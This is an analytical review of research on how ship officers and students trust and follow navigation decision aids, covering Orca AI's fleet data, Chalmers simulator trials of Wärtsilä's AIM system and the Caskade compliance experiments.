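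The kind of needless alert may also matter. Song and Wolfe cite earlier driving studies in which unnecessary alarms reduced compliance less than false ones, apparently because drivers could see a plausible reason for the unnecessary ones. A bridge officer can see such a reason when the picture shows a real boat that will pass clear, but not when it shows empty sea. Two systems with the same precision could therefore get different responses if one produced mostly nuisance alerts and the other mostly false alerts.

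Checking also teaches the officer how good the system is. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a simulated quality-control task with advice from a system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. With the more accurate system, this feedback increased their trust, use of the advice and performance. With the less accurate system, students used the advice more than they should have, and feedback did not correct this. An officer who looks at the sea after each alert gets similar feedback, at least in good visibility, but this feedback may do more to build deserved trust than to reduce misplaced trust.

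### The NorthStandard study

The larger of the two projects used data from 139 ships in ordinary service. Marine Link's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of AI on Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that the ships covered more than 10.8 million miles, an average of about 78,000 miles each. NorthStandard is a P&I club, a mutual insurer that covers shipowners' liabilities to others. The study compared the number of high-severity close encounters in the first three months after installation with the number in months 10 to 12. It defined these encounters using CPA, TCPA, the COLREGs situation and traffic density.

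These encounters fell by 22% within the first six months and by 52% over the full 12, and the improvement was consistent across ships of different ages. The article attributes the whole reduction to Orca AI's system. Orca AI benefits from that conclusion because it sells the system. NorthStandard has a financial reason to want fewer collisions, and so to learn what works, but it published the result jointly with Orca AI. Marine Link mentions no independent check of the analysis.

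Both periods came after installation, so the study does not compare ships with and without the system. Encounters might have fallen sharply as soon as the system was installed, in which case the 52% drop understates the benefit. They might equally have risen while crews got used to the new display and then returned to normal.

Marine Link does not mention a comparison fleet either. Clarke, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data*, explain that outcomes in a before-and-after study can change because of wider trends unrelated to the intervention. Outcomes can also return to normal after an unusually bad period (regression to the mean). A shipping company that installed cameras after a run of near misses would probably have had fewer near misses the next year even without the cameras. Season is also a problem, because each ship's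 months 1 to 3 and months 10 to 12 fall at different times of year.

A comparison fleet would help separate these causes. Suppose that close encounters fell from 100 in the early period to 60 in the later one on similar ships without the system, and from 100 to 48 on ships with it. Researchers could then attribute a reduction of about 20% to the system, from 60 to 48, rather than the full 52%. They could count close encounters for both groups from AIS records, although differences between the companies that buy such systems and those that don't would still complicate the result.

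The article reports that close encounters fell by 52% overall, but by only 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% in the China Sea and the Sea of Japan. Either the reductions were much larger elsewhere or the ships spent less of the later period in busy waters. If ships have 10 close encounters per 10,000 miles in busy waters and one in open waters, moving from half their miles in busy waters to a quarter would reduce the overall rate by 41%, with no change in how anyone navigates.

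Even if the system caused the whole reduction, this would not show that officers followed its alerts. They might have spotted ships on the camera display and turned before any alert sounded. They might also have kept farther from other ships because managers ashore could see the encounter data, which the shipowner Seaspan uses in its own procedures. Marine Link reports better adherence to companies' safety management systems in open waters, which monitoring from shore would explain at least as well as compliance with alerts would. In some encounters, the other ship may have turned instead.

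The study's most direct evidence about crew behaviour is that crews used the platform more in congested waters. Marine Link gives no usage figures and does not define use. It interprets the increase as crews relying more on the system where navigation is hardest. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that officers abandon the system when they are busy. But the increase also fits less favourable explanations, because more traffic produces more alerts. For example, if an officer examines five of 10 alerts on an open-water watch and 12 of 40 on a congested watch, use has more than doubled, but the share of alerts examined has fallen from 50% to 30%.

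## Swedish simulator trials of suggested manoeuvres

Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM) suggests a change of course or speed, while an alert from a camera system leaves the officer to decide what to do. In late 2020, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg tested AIM with 19 Swedish navigators in a bridge simulator. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) compares the navigators' plans and manoeuvres with AIM's suggestions. Another 2022 article, by Aylward and colleagues, is based on the interviews from the same trial.

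AIM grew out of the trial manoeuvre function on ARPA, which tests one course or speed at a time. According to Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*, faster computers made it possible to try every manoeuvre and pick the best. Wärtsilä did not disclose the algorithm to the researchers. Its *Bulgaria VTMIS*, which announces the delivery of AIM to a shore traffic centre in Varna in 2019, describes AIM as based on machine learning. The navigators in the simulator trial thought AIM's suggestions came from fairly simple calculations with straight lines.

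When Wärtsilä wrote its undated account, only ports had deployed AIM. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) reports that the system was still under development for crewed ships in March 2023. The trial therefore shows how navigators responded to AIM in a simulator, and there are no records from ships to compare with the results.

### How AIM times and chooses a suggestion

AIM combines the positions, courses and speeds of other ships with the chart, own ship's planned route and own ship's ability to turn and stop. The officer sets limits for CPA and TCPA. When a target falls within both limits, AIM shows it in red, as an ARPA would, and displays a suggested manoeuvre within a couple of minutes.

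The CPA limit is the distance that AIM tries to keep from other ships, so a larger limit usually produces a bigger change of course or speed. If AIM finds no manoeuvre that keeps this distance, it lowers the limit and notifies the officer.

The TCPA limit determines when the suggestion appears. This also affects its size, because a late turn has to be larger than an early one. In the crossing encounter worked through earlier, own ship could pass 0.5 miles behind the target by turning 13° to starboard at once. After eight minutes the same CPA would require a turn of 26°, and after twelve minutes 49°. (These figures again assume that the ship turns instantly and loses no speed.)

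The 13° turn takes the ship least out of her way, but the officer on the other ship may not notice it. Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires a change of course to be large enough, if circumstances allow, for those on the other ship to notice readily. An officer who prefers to wait a little and then make a larger turn may therefore find AIM's advice premature, even though both turns would clear the target by the same distance.

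A third setting, the action time, is the minimum delay before the suggested manoeuvre begins. The researchers set it at two minutes. If the officer does nothing, AIM keeps recalculating, and a later suggestion may be quite different from the first.

Like the ordinary CPA formula, all these calculations assume that the other ships hold their course and speed, because AIS and radar do not show what another officer intends. The assumption is reasonable for a stand-on vessel but much less so for one that must give way.

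The assumption confused some navigators whose own ship was the stand-on vessel. They expected no suggestion, but AIM displayed one to hold course and speed for at least 15 minutes, then manoeuvre only if the other ships had still not acted. An officer who saw the turn on the screen but overlooked the delay could have mistaken a last resort for an immediate recommendation.

AIM highlights one primary suggestion, the manoeuvre it would carry out on an autonomous ship. A dashed line points to the target that matters most, although the manoeuvre should clear the others too. The officer can also open alternatives. In one example, the primary suggestion was to slow to 17 knots, and the alternatives included a turn to port and a full circle to starboard. AIM did not label the circle as an emergency manoeuvre, and some navigators thought it was meant to be as good as the other options.

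Before accepting a suggestion, the officer can use "play ahead" to preview it on the screen. The display moves own ship along the proposed track and the targets along their present courses, showing where each vessel would end up and when own ship could return to its route. The preview cannot show what would happen if a target changed course.

An accepted suggestion becomes the ship's new route. If the autopilot is set to follow the route, it makes the turn by itself, though the officer normally still has to change speed by hand. AIM checks the new route for charted dangers, but only within 0.1 nautical miles (about 185 metres) on either side. It is therefore very easy for an officer to follow a suggestion without checking it, probably easier than making the same turn without the system.

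### Nineteen navigators and three ships

Seven of the 19 participants were fourth-year students on a master mariner course. Only three were working as officers of the watch or senior officers. The others were four Chalmers teachers, two pilots, a director, a researcher and one person without a current job. All were Swedish men, and none was paid for taking part. Fifteen said beforehand that they were positive or very positive about receiving decision support, and nobody was negative.

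The participants sailed in groups of three, each alone on the bridge of a different ship, Alpha, Bravo or Charlie. Each ship was traffic for the other two. The three scenarios were set off Anholt and Halland, between Denmark and Sweden, and in the Fehmarn area of the Baltic. Each lasted about 25 minutes and combined crossing, overtaking or head-on encounters.

Every navigator sailed some scenarios with AIM and some without, but never the same scenario both ways. This prevented navigators from reusing a solution, but it also ruled out comparing how the same navigator handled an encounter with and without AIM. Weber and colleagues list 30 trials without AIM and 33 with it, counting each ship separately. That makes 63 trials, although 19 people sailing three scenarios each would make 57. They mention late cancellations because of COVID-19 but do not explain the difference. Their main comparisons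 cover between 55 and 58 trials.

The researchers set the CPA limit at 0.5 miles after consulting experts and studies of how closely ships pass in those waters. They chose a TCPA limit of 24 minutes largely so that suggestions would appear at the start of a short scenario. This limit turned out to be fairly realistic, as a study of AIS records from Norwegian waters, which Weber and colleagues cite, found that ships take avoiding action 18 to 20 minutes before the CPA on average, with wide variation.

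Other conditions were much easier than those at sea, with good visibility and no wind or current. For technical reasons, AIM received AIS data but no radar data. This mattered little in calm water with three ships that all transmitted AIS, but it would matter a great deal at sea. The scenarios also included no fishing boats that were unlit or not transmitting, which give an officer the best reason to override a suggestion.

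Each navigator also used AIM for only 25 to 50 minutes, because at least one of their three scenarios did not include it. That is long enough to form a first impression, but not to learn where the system fails or to start accepting its advice out of habit.

### How often plans matched the suggestions

At the start of each scenario, the navigators had about ten minutes to assess the traffic as if taking over a watch. They wrote down which target they would respond to, what they would do and when, and what they expected the other ships to do. The researchers compared these answers with AIM's first suggestions and with the recorded tracks.

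| Comparison | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator's main target and AIM's main target | 44 (79%) | – | 12 (21%) |
| Navigator's plan and AIM's primary suggestion | 17 (31%) | 23 (42%) | 15 (27%) |
| Navigator's plan and AIM's first alternative | 8 (15%) | 9 (16%) | 38 (69%) |
| Navigator's plan and AIM's second alternative | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) | 38 (88%) |
| Navigator's actual manoeuvre and own plan | 33 (57%) | 18 (31%) | 7 (12%) |
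| Forecast for another ship and AIM's primary suggestion to her | 56 (51%) | – | 54 (49%) |
| Forecast for another ship and her actual manoeuvre | 48 (44%) | 19 (17%) | 42 (39%) |

Weber and colleagues combine the full and partial matches and conclude that about 73% of plans agreed with the primary suggestion. A partial match means the same kind of manoeuvre made later, and so with a larger change of course or speed. If timing counts as part of the advice, only 31% of plans agreed with it closely. The categories were also broad enough to overlap, so the 55 plans produced 62 matches across the three suggestions.

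Even so, much of the disagreement was about when to act. The navigators often chose the same manoeuvre as AIM but wanted to wait to see whether the situation developed as expected. A lower TCPA limit would probably have brought the suggestions closer to their plans, but would not necessarily have made the advice better, because it would have left less time to deal with a surprise.

The 73% suggests that most of these navigators would have found AIM's advice sensible in fairly simple traffic. None of the figures measures compliance, and they include trials where the navigator had no AIM on the bridge.

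Agreement about the main target varied by ship, from 62% on Alpha to 93% on Charlie. One reason was the Anholt scenario, where Bravo's encounter with Alpha was close to the boundary between crossing and overtaking. AIM calculated the angle and classified the encounter as a crossing in which Bravo had to give way. Several navigators on Alpha believed they were overtaking Bravo and so had to keep clear themselves.

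AIM was right about the angle, but the COLREGs support the navigators' caution. Under Rule 13, an officer who is unsure whether their ship is overtaking must assume that it is. Some navigators on Bravo also mistakenly thought that Alpha was overtaking them. If Alpha's officer had adopted AIM's classification while Bravo's officer still believed Alpha was overtaking, each could have waited for the other to act.

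Fewer than half of the forecasts of what other ships would do were fully correct, even though the encounters involved only three ships. Wrong forecasts rarely disrupted anyone's own plan, since a small adjustment was usually enough, and Weber and colleagues report that none led to an unsafe situation.

### Whether AIM changed what the navigators did

The researchers looked for signs that AIM had influenced navigators by comparing each navigator's plan with the manoeuvre that followed. They classed influence as likely if the navigator departed from the plan and did what AIM suggested. In unclear cases, they watched recordings of the AIM screen to see, for example, whether the navigator had tried to accept a suggestion or kept returning to it.

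The researchers found likely influence in 11 of the 29 trials they classified (38%), possible or unclear influence in two, and none in 16. Of the 11 likely cases, six were on Bravo, four on Alpha and one on Charlie. Charlie's low figure makes sense because it was purely the stand-on vessel in two of the three scenarios and had little to do.

The 11 trials are the study's closest measure of compliance, but AIM's advice may not have caused the change of plan in all of them. Navigators also change their plans for other reasons, mainly because another ship does something unexpected. Across all trials, with and without AIM, 25 of 58 manoeuvres departed at least partly from the plan. At that rate, 12 or 13 of the 29 navigators would have changed something even if AIM had no effect, and some would have moved towards one of its several suggestions by chance.

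The trials without AIM could have helped to settle this. The researchers knew what AIM suggested at the start of each scenario, so they could have counted how often navigators who never saw the suggestion chose a similar manoeuvre anyway. But they do not give separate figures for the trials with and without AIM.

It is also unclear whether the navigators wrote their plans before they could see AIM's suggestions. The researchers say in one passage that the instructor switched AIM on after the navigators had completed the questionnaire, but in another they list AIM among the sources navigators could consult while completing it. If some had already seen the suggestions, AIM may have shaped their plans, and comparing plans with manoeuvres would miss that influence.

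The researchers' definition puts a navigator whose plan already matched AIM's advice in the unclear group, because following the plan and following the advice would look the same. At least 10 of the trials with AIM must have begun with a full or partial match, since there were 40 matches in total and only 30 trials without AIM. Yet the unclear group contains only two trials. Some of the others may have been counted as likely influence because the navigator acted earlier than planned, and some may have been counted as no influence. The figure of 38% is therefore a rough estimate at best.

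### A disagreement off Halland

In the Halland scenario, Alpha was overtaking Charlie, 2.9 miles away, and meeting Bravo head-on, 12.3 miles away. Land lay to starboard of Alpha and Charlie. AIM treated Charlie as Alpha's main target, probably because Charlie was closer, and its primary suggestion was a distinct turn to port to overtake Charlie. Many navigators on Alpha were more concerned about Bravo, and only one considered going to port.

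Rule 14 requires two power-driven ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard. A turn to port appears to breach this rule, but it takes Alpha away from the land and from Charlie. It also avoids AIM's alternative of overtaking on Charlie's starboard side, the side towards which Charlie was likely to turn to keep clear of Bravo. One can also argue that the rule does not yet apply to a ship 12 miles away.

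The distance is less reassuring given how fast the ships were closing. AIM made its suggestion at the start of the scenario, so the TCPA was at most 24 minutes, and Alpha and Bravo must have been closing at at least about 31 knots. Alpha was gaining on Charlie much more slowly. Weber and colleagues note that all three ships had almost the same TCPA to one another, which casts doubt on whether AIM should choose a main target by distance.

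The bigger problem was AIM's advice to Bravo, which was to turn to starboard, as Rule 14 requires. Each ship's suggested turn was safe only if the other ship held her course. If both officers had accepted their primary suggestions, the ships would have turned towards the same side and could have ended up in a new crossing encounter.

Most navigators on Alpha instead passed Charlie on her port side and expected Bravo to turn far enough to starboard to clear them both. Weber and colleagues observe that this may itself break the COLREGs, since Alpha also has a duty to turn. The navigators' choice also relied on an assumption about Bravo, but the rules and the nearby land both gave her reason to turn, so this was safer than assuming she would do nothing.

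A navigator who rejected the port turn for this reason overrode AIM on sound grounds. The tracks cannot show how many did so. Slowing down and staying behind Charlie might have been safer still, but AIM did not suggest it.

In the follow-up project, Weber and colleagues ran similar scenarios with algorithms controlling every ship. Different settings produced different manoeuvres, which made the ships hard to predict, while the human navigators' tracks had been comparatively orderly. As more ships carry systems that suggest manoeuvres, officers who follow the suggestions without checking them could make crewed ships less predictable too.

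### Why the navigators wanted an adviser

After the last scenario, each group of three discussed the system with the researchers for about an hour. The navigators mostly described AIM as something to check their own thinking against, and they liked it best when it agreed with them. One called it a "buddy" and another a "thought checker".

Early suggestions seemed to affect how navigators judged AIM afterwards. When an early suggestion conflicted with a navigator's plan, the navigator tended to criticize AIM strongly and stop treating it as useful, and some considered it potentially dangerous. Navigators who had seen an early suggestion match their plan were more tolerant of later ones that did not.

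This is an understandable way to judge a new colleague, but a poor way to decide how much to trust AIM. An early match in a simple crossing shows that AIM and the navigator apply the same rules to it, but is little evidence of how well AIM will handle three ships and a coastline ten minutes later. A conflict over timing may result only from the TCPA limit that someone chose before the watch.

After less than an hour's use, one navigator guessed that an officer could rely on such a tool eight times out of ten, and added that officers should not be afraid to say it was wrong. The navigators generally recommended a similar attitude, with officers treating the suggestion as one more piece of information and making the decision themselves. Aylward and colleagues therefore propose calling AIM an "advisory system", a term already used in aviation and nuclear power.

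The navigators valued the "play ahead" feature most. Radar shows the present situation, and even experienced navigators find it hard to picture how several ships will move after a turn, or when it will be safe to return to the route. They were happy to let a computer calculate this and then judge the result themselves. The display can be useful even to an officer who rejects the manoeuvre AIM suggests.

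The navigators expected AIM to be less useful in heavy traffic, where they would prefer to look out of the window and use ARPA. But crews on ships with Orca AI's camera platform used it more in congested waters. The two findings are compatible, because a suggested manoeuvre takes longer to check than a camera picture, especially with many ships around. The navigators were also predicting their own behaviour, whereas the Orca AI data came from ships in service.

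Most participants said they would like to have AIM at sea. They found it very easy to use, which they did not say of much other bridge equipment. Nearly four-fifths of them were positive about decision support from the start, so a less favourable group might have liked AIM less. The group discussions may also have encouraged agreement, particularly where students sat with teachers or pilots. Wärtsilä gave technical support, and a Swedish Transport Administration programme funded the work.

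A less experienced navigator objected to yet another separate screen and said he would not focus on it, which suggests he would ignore its advice. Several participants called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it produced its suggestions. Researchers have since tried to address this in experiments with explanations.

### Seamanship and lost skill

All the navigators agreed that AIM had no seamanship, and that no algorithm could have it. They found seamanship hard to define, but most said it included an overview of the whole situation and an understanding of how one's own manoeuvre would affect the other ships. AIM assesses the traffic from own ship's position and does not account for how two other ships will have to manoeuvre around each other.

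The Halland encounter shows that the criticism is fair, but the navigators did not account for the relations between other ships especially well themselves. They said these relations were important, yet often seemed to forecast each ship's behaviour only in relation to their own. Weber and colleagues consider this one reason for the poor forecasts. The navigators were better at adapting once a forecast had failed. An officer who defers to a suggestion for too long could lose the time needed to adapt.

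Some navigators feared that AIM would tempt colleagues, especially novices, to stop thinking through encounters for themselves. They wanted as much training in basic navigation and the COLREGs as before, and thought this knowledge might become even more important because officers need it to recognize bad suggestions. They also felt that manufacturers should not market these systems to inexperienced, tired or poorly trained officers.

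The trial provides no evidence about whether skills would decline, because an afternoon is too short for navigators to lose the ability to judge a crossing and the researchers did not test their skills before and after. The worry is still reasonable, since seven participants were students, who would enter the profession with much less unaided practice than the older men in the group. A useful test would follow new officers for a year or more and then have them handle encounters with the system switched off.

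The researchers also did not publish figures for COLREGs breaches or passing distances with and without AIM. The navigators believed that AIM could improve safety, but the trial does not show whether it did. An earlier Chalmers experiment with a different aid made that comparison, and its results give reason not to rely on such beliefs.

### What happened when ships shared their routes

Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, tested a function that displays other ships' planned routes on ECDIS. It shows the next seven waypoints, the points where a ship plans to change course. An additional layer predicts where and when two ships will meet if both follow their routes at their present speeds. The function does not suggest a manoeuvre, but it supplies the other ship's intended route, which AIM lacks.

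The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, had worried that officers would use these routes instead of radar and their own eyes to avoid collisions. The developers intended the function for planning at longer range. In October 2018, 24 experienced navigators tried it in simulators, 12 at Chalmers and 12 at the Warsash maritime school in Southampton. Nineteen came from Sweden or the United Kingdom and the rest from Latvia and Nigeria. Different navigators sailed the same six scenarios with and without the function, again with three ships, in daylight and calm weather.

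The navigators used the shared routes in every trial where the function was available, and in 68% of those trials they said they had based a decision on them. In 96% they said the function had improved their awareness of the situation. When asked at the end of the day, 17 of the 24 navigators said the information was trustworthy most of the time or always, and none chose "never".

With the function, they took action earlier, at an average of 4.1 miles from the other ship instead of 3.6, and passed farther from it, with an average CPA of 1.1 miles instead of 0.9. But breaches of the COLREGs rose from two to 11. Eight of the 11 occurred in the crossing scenarios in more open water, where the rules alone would have given a fairly straightforward answer.

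Aylward and colleagues counted a breach when a navigator acted against the rules within 3.5 miles of the other ship and less than 12 minutes before the closest point of approach, even if the two ships had agreed on the manoeuvre by radio. No breach led to a collision. The researchers recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it for each scenario, so some breaches may have been arrangements that both officers understood.

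The researchers warn that the numbers are too small to support statistical conclusions. If each of the 13 breaches had been equally likely to occur with or without the function, a split at least as uneven as 11 to two would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the breaches were independent, but they were not, because one navigator could commit several and one ship's odd manoeuvre could provoke another's. The result justifies further investigation but does not establish that the function caused the increase.

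Suppose that, in the crossing encounter where own ship has to give way, the target's displayed route turns north in six minutes. The two ships would then run almost parallel, more than two miles apart, and would no longer cross. An officer who trusts the route may decide to keep course and speed. But the target's officer might postpone the turn because of a fishing boat and not update the route. If own ship's officer waited for that turn until twelve minutes into the encounter, a 30° turn to starboard would then give a CPA of only about 0.2 miles, compared with 1.4 miles for the same turn at the start.

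In this example the officer has read the screen correctly and the route was genuine when the other ship broadcast it. The mistake is assuming that the ship will keep to it. One of the simulator scenarios, set in the Dover Strait, made a similar mistake tempting. The routes suggested that no close encounter would develop if every ship kept to her plan, but relying on this could breach the COLREGs.

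The navigators had spent the day using the function at every opportunity, but 14 of the 24 then rated the risk of over-reliance as high or extremely high. Seventeen thought it likely that officers would shift from radar and visual checks to the route display when judging the risk of collision.

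## Experiments in which the advice is sometimes wrong

The Swedish researchers could count how often navigators agreed with AIM, but they had not established which of its suggestions were bad, so they could not tell when a navigator had accepted a poor one. A group of psychologists in the United States has avoided this problem by deciding in advance which recommendations are wrong. Their experiments are less realistic, however, because the participants were students steering a ship symbol on a screen.

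### Safe distance and the rules in the 2020 study

Wickens, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, studied how 87 people chose to balance safety, a short route and the rules when avoiding another ship. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, then added an aid that recommended which way to turn and was sometimes wrong.

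In the first experiment, the aid's advice was based only on safe distance, and it recommended whichever turn left more room between the ships. In the second, the advice was also based on efficiency (how little the ship departed from its course) and the rules of the road. Students in both experiments relied on the aid heavily but not completely. They were more willing to follow it when its advice agreed with the rules, even if that meant passing closer to the other ship, and this preference was stronger in the second experiment. In both, the trust that students reported poorly predicted how much they relied on the aid.

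*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a later paper from the same group (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), gives some figures for the 2020 study. The aid was right 87% of the time, and the students followed it 71% of the time. They accepted 89% of recommendations to turn right, which took their ship behind the other one as the rules prefer, and 63% of recommendations to turn left. They passed more than twice as far from the other ship when they followed the aid as when they did not. But the students chose when to refuse the advice, so part of that difference may be due to the kind of encounter in which they refused it.

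Participants also followed 85% of the wrong recommendations, a higher rate than for recommendations overall, possibly because when the better turn was to the left, the wrong advice was to turn right, which matched the rule they had just learned.

### Two experiments with an aid called Caskade

Pharmer and colleagues ran two further experiments with psychology undergraduates, who took part online for course credit. Each session lasted about 45 minutes and contained 40 encounters, each with one other ship. The student needed to turn in 32 of them and could safely stay on course in the other eight.

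The aid, Caskade, gave its recommendation after 16 seconds. The student then had eight seconds to pause the display and choose a turn of 15° or 30° to either side. The student could not change speed or correct the turn afterwards. Six seconds later, a score appeared that combined passing distance, efficiency and compliance with the rules.

Caskade used the same three factors. It gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 for each factor and recommended the turn with the smaller total. Suppose a right turn has penalties of 0.9 for distance, 0.8 for efficiency and 0 for the rules, while a left turn has 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Caskade would recommend the left turn, even though it breaks the rules, because its total is 1.4 and the right turn's is 1.7.

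The researchers told the students which factors Caskade considered, but not how it combined them. They also said it was imperfect, without revealing how often it erred.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 56 |
| Correct turn recommendations | 28 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Correct turn recommendations that students followed | 72% | 75% |
| Wrong turn recommendations that students followed | 68% | 57% |
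| Correct advice to stay on course that students followed | 75% | About 86% |

In the first experiment, students followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, students followed correct advice 19 percentage points more often than wrong advice, a statistically significant difference, so they had some ability to tell when Caskade was wrong. They still followed about 57% of its wrong recommendations. That figure is approximate because the paper separately reports 46% for wrong left turns and 54% for wrong right turns, which cannot average 57%.

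In the first experiment, at least, the direction of the turn mattered more than whether the advice was correct. Students followed 82% of correct recommendations to turn right and 61% of correct recommendations to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues regard the 61% as an improvement on the 2020 study, for which they give a figure of 48%. They credit the new instructions, which explained that Caskade had taken the rules into account. A student who knows this has more reason to think that a left turn is a deliberate exception.

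The explanation is sensible, but the comparison is weak. The paper also gives the 63% mentioned above for left turns in 2020, and compared with that figure there was no improvement. The two numbers may come from different experiments within the 2020 study, one of which already had the rules in its algorithm. In *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (2021), an earlier report of the first Caskade experiment, Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues say that the incentives changed along with the algorithm. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the researchers would have had to give them to only half of the students.

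It is also debatable whether these students should have complied more. In the earlier crossing example, an officer would be right to reject the turn to port despite its larger CPA, but Caskade could count such a turn as correct. A student who refused it would then appear to rely too little on the aid, even though an examiner of deck officers might well approve of the refusal.

The passing distances raise a similar doubt about the advice that counted as wrong. In the second experiment, students who followed wrong recommendations passed 56 to 58 pixels from the other ship on average, while those who rejected them passed at about 21 pixels. Following bad advice should have brought the ships closer together. The two rows may be swapped in the paper, or the recommendations may have been inefficient or against the rules but still left more room. The compliance rates are usable either way, but the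 experiment does not show that following Caskade's errors put anyone in more danger.

Passing distance is an incomplete measure of performance. In the first experiment, students who rejected correct advice to stay on course turned to avoid a ship that was going to miss them anyway, yet they passed it at a distance of 69 pixels, compared with 33 for those who accepted the advice.

### A confidence rating beside the recommendation

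Half of the students in the second experiment also saw a percentage rating of Caskade's confidence in its recommendation. A low rating is meant to make an officer check more carefully. Caskade made its errors on the harder encounters, where the two turns led to similar passing distances, and the ratings fell as the difficulty rose.

The confidence ratings made no significant difference to compliance, passing distance or trust. Students who saw them followed 76% of correct recommendations and 61% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 51% for students who didn't. The higher figure for wrong recommendations could be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect on the share of wrong advice followed could plausibly be anywhere from an 8-point fall to a 26-point rise. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that confidence ratings help, and doesn't rule out that they do harm.

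The particular ratings may have been part of the trouble:

| Difficulty | Encounters | Confidence shown | Caskade actually correct | Students' compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 12 | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Caskade's accuracy varied by about 41 percentage points between easy and hard encounters, but its rating never moved by more than 15. The rating was too low when Caskade was certain to be right and too high when it was least reliable. Even the lowest rating meant that the recommendation was probably right, so a student who took the ratings literally would have seen no reason to reject any recommendation. A rating that dropped to 30% in bad conditions might have had more effect.

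Pharmer and colleagues expected students to rely on Caskade more in hard encounters, but the students relied on it less. The researchers suggest that the students noticed the errors there, lost trust and perhaps overestimated their own ability. However, compliance fell far less steeply than accuracy. The same three researchers had already reported the failure of the ratings in *When Transparency Fails* (2022), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

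Trust predicted behaviour somewhat better in these experiments than in the 2020 study, but still only to a limited extent. The correlation between students' trust ratings and their compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 with confidence ratings and 0.67 without. Squaring these correlations shows that trust and compliance shared 20%, 35% and 45% of their variation. The students rated their trust at the end of the session, when they knew how often they had followed the advice, which may have raised the correlations.

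### The arithmetic of advice that is right 75% of the time

In Pharmer and colleagues' view, people should follow an aid about as often as it is right, so someone whose aid is right 75% of the time should follow it about 75% of the time. This is the best policy only if the person can tell which recommendations to reject.

Suppose a student faces 32 encounters in which one direction is better. The student feels sure in half of them and is right in 90% of those, and guesses in the other half and is right in 50%, so without the aid the student would choose the better direction 70% of the time. The aid is right 75% of the time in both halves.

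| Policy | Better turns out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 24 | 75% |
| Never uses the aid | 22.4 | 70% |
| Decides alone when sure, follows the aid when unsure | 26.4 | 82.5% |
| Follows 24 recommendations chosen at random, does the opposite of the other 8 | 20 | 62.5% |

Under the last policy, the student's compliance matches the aid's reliability exactly, but the result is the worst. Selective following gives the best result because the student uses the aid only where their own judgement is poor.

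The ranking changes with skill. Someone who is right 85% of the time unaided would make 27.2 good turns on average by never using the aid, three more than by always following it. An experienced officer in a simple crossing may be this accurate.

The gain from selective following also depends on the aid and the person making different mistakes. Suppose instead that the aid is right in 95% of the encounters where the student feels sure and in 55% of those where the student is guessing. Its overall reliability is still 75%, but it now does better than the student in both groups, so the best policy is to always follow it. Caskade's errors fit this pattern, since it made none in the easy encounters. The students had only the screen to go on, which showed the same two ships that Caskade had. An officer who can see a fishing boat that the system cannot detect can contribute much more.

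The actual students did worse than blind followers would have done. If h is the share of correct recommendations that someone follows and w is the share of wrong ones, then in the second experiment:

number of better turns = 24h + 8(1 − w)

With h at 0.753 and w at 0.566, the formula gives about 21.5 better turns, compared with 24 for always following. It assumes that a student who rejected one turn made the other. On average, a student rejected 3.5 wrong recommendations and 5.9 correct ones. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 21.4 better turns, compared with 28 for always following. The more reliable aid therefore led to no better choices, because the students were worse at picking out its errors.

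These counts give every mistake equal weight, but at sea some mistakes are more serious than others. Rejecting a good suggestion may only lose a few minutes, while following a bad one can create a collision risk. If following a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the students in the second experiment did better than someone who follows every recommendation. For the same to be true of the participants in the first experiment, it would have to be more than six times as bad.

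Neither experiment had a group without Caskade, so nobody knows how well these students would have done without it. Pharmer and colleagues mention that the aid in the 2020 study was only slightly more accurate than an unaided person. If the same was true of Caskade in the first experiment, the students may have done better without it.

The students also could not have chosen the best policy with any confidence, because they did not know how reliable the aid was. Telling them might have helped less than expected. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on decision efficiency, describe a warehouse simulation in which the automation was right 75% of the time, but the researchers told each participant that the figure was 60%, 75% or 90%. Participants who were told the true figure still underestimated the system, while those told 90% judged it more accurately.

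### From students to certificated officers

Several features of the Caskade task probably made students follow more wrong advice than officers would. The students had just learned the rules, had eight seconds to decide and could not look out of a window. In the crossing encounter worked through earlier, the officer had about 16 minutes. Officers also risk losing their ship and their certificate, while the students risked only points.

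Other features, by contrast, may have made the students more likely than officers to reject advice. The students met a wrong recommendation every few minutes and received a score after every turn, so they had regular reminders that Caskade could fail. An officer might use a good system for months without seeing a serious error, and would rarely find out whether a rejected suggestion would have worked better. Students may also have rejected advice out of curiosity. Aylward and colleagues note that people in simulated settings sometimes knowingly accept worse results to learn how the automation behaves.

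The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra work, and when they held favourable views of AI. Rejecting Caskade's advice took no more effort than accepting it. On a ship with AIM, however, a suggestion becomes the new route if the officer accepts it, but an officer who disagrees has to plan another one. The Swedish navigators, most of whom welcomed decision support before they tried it, would have had both reasons to let an error pass.

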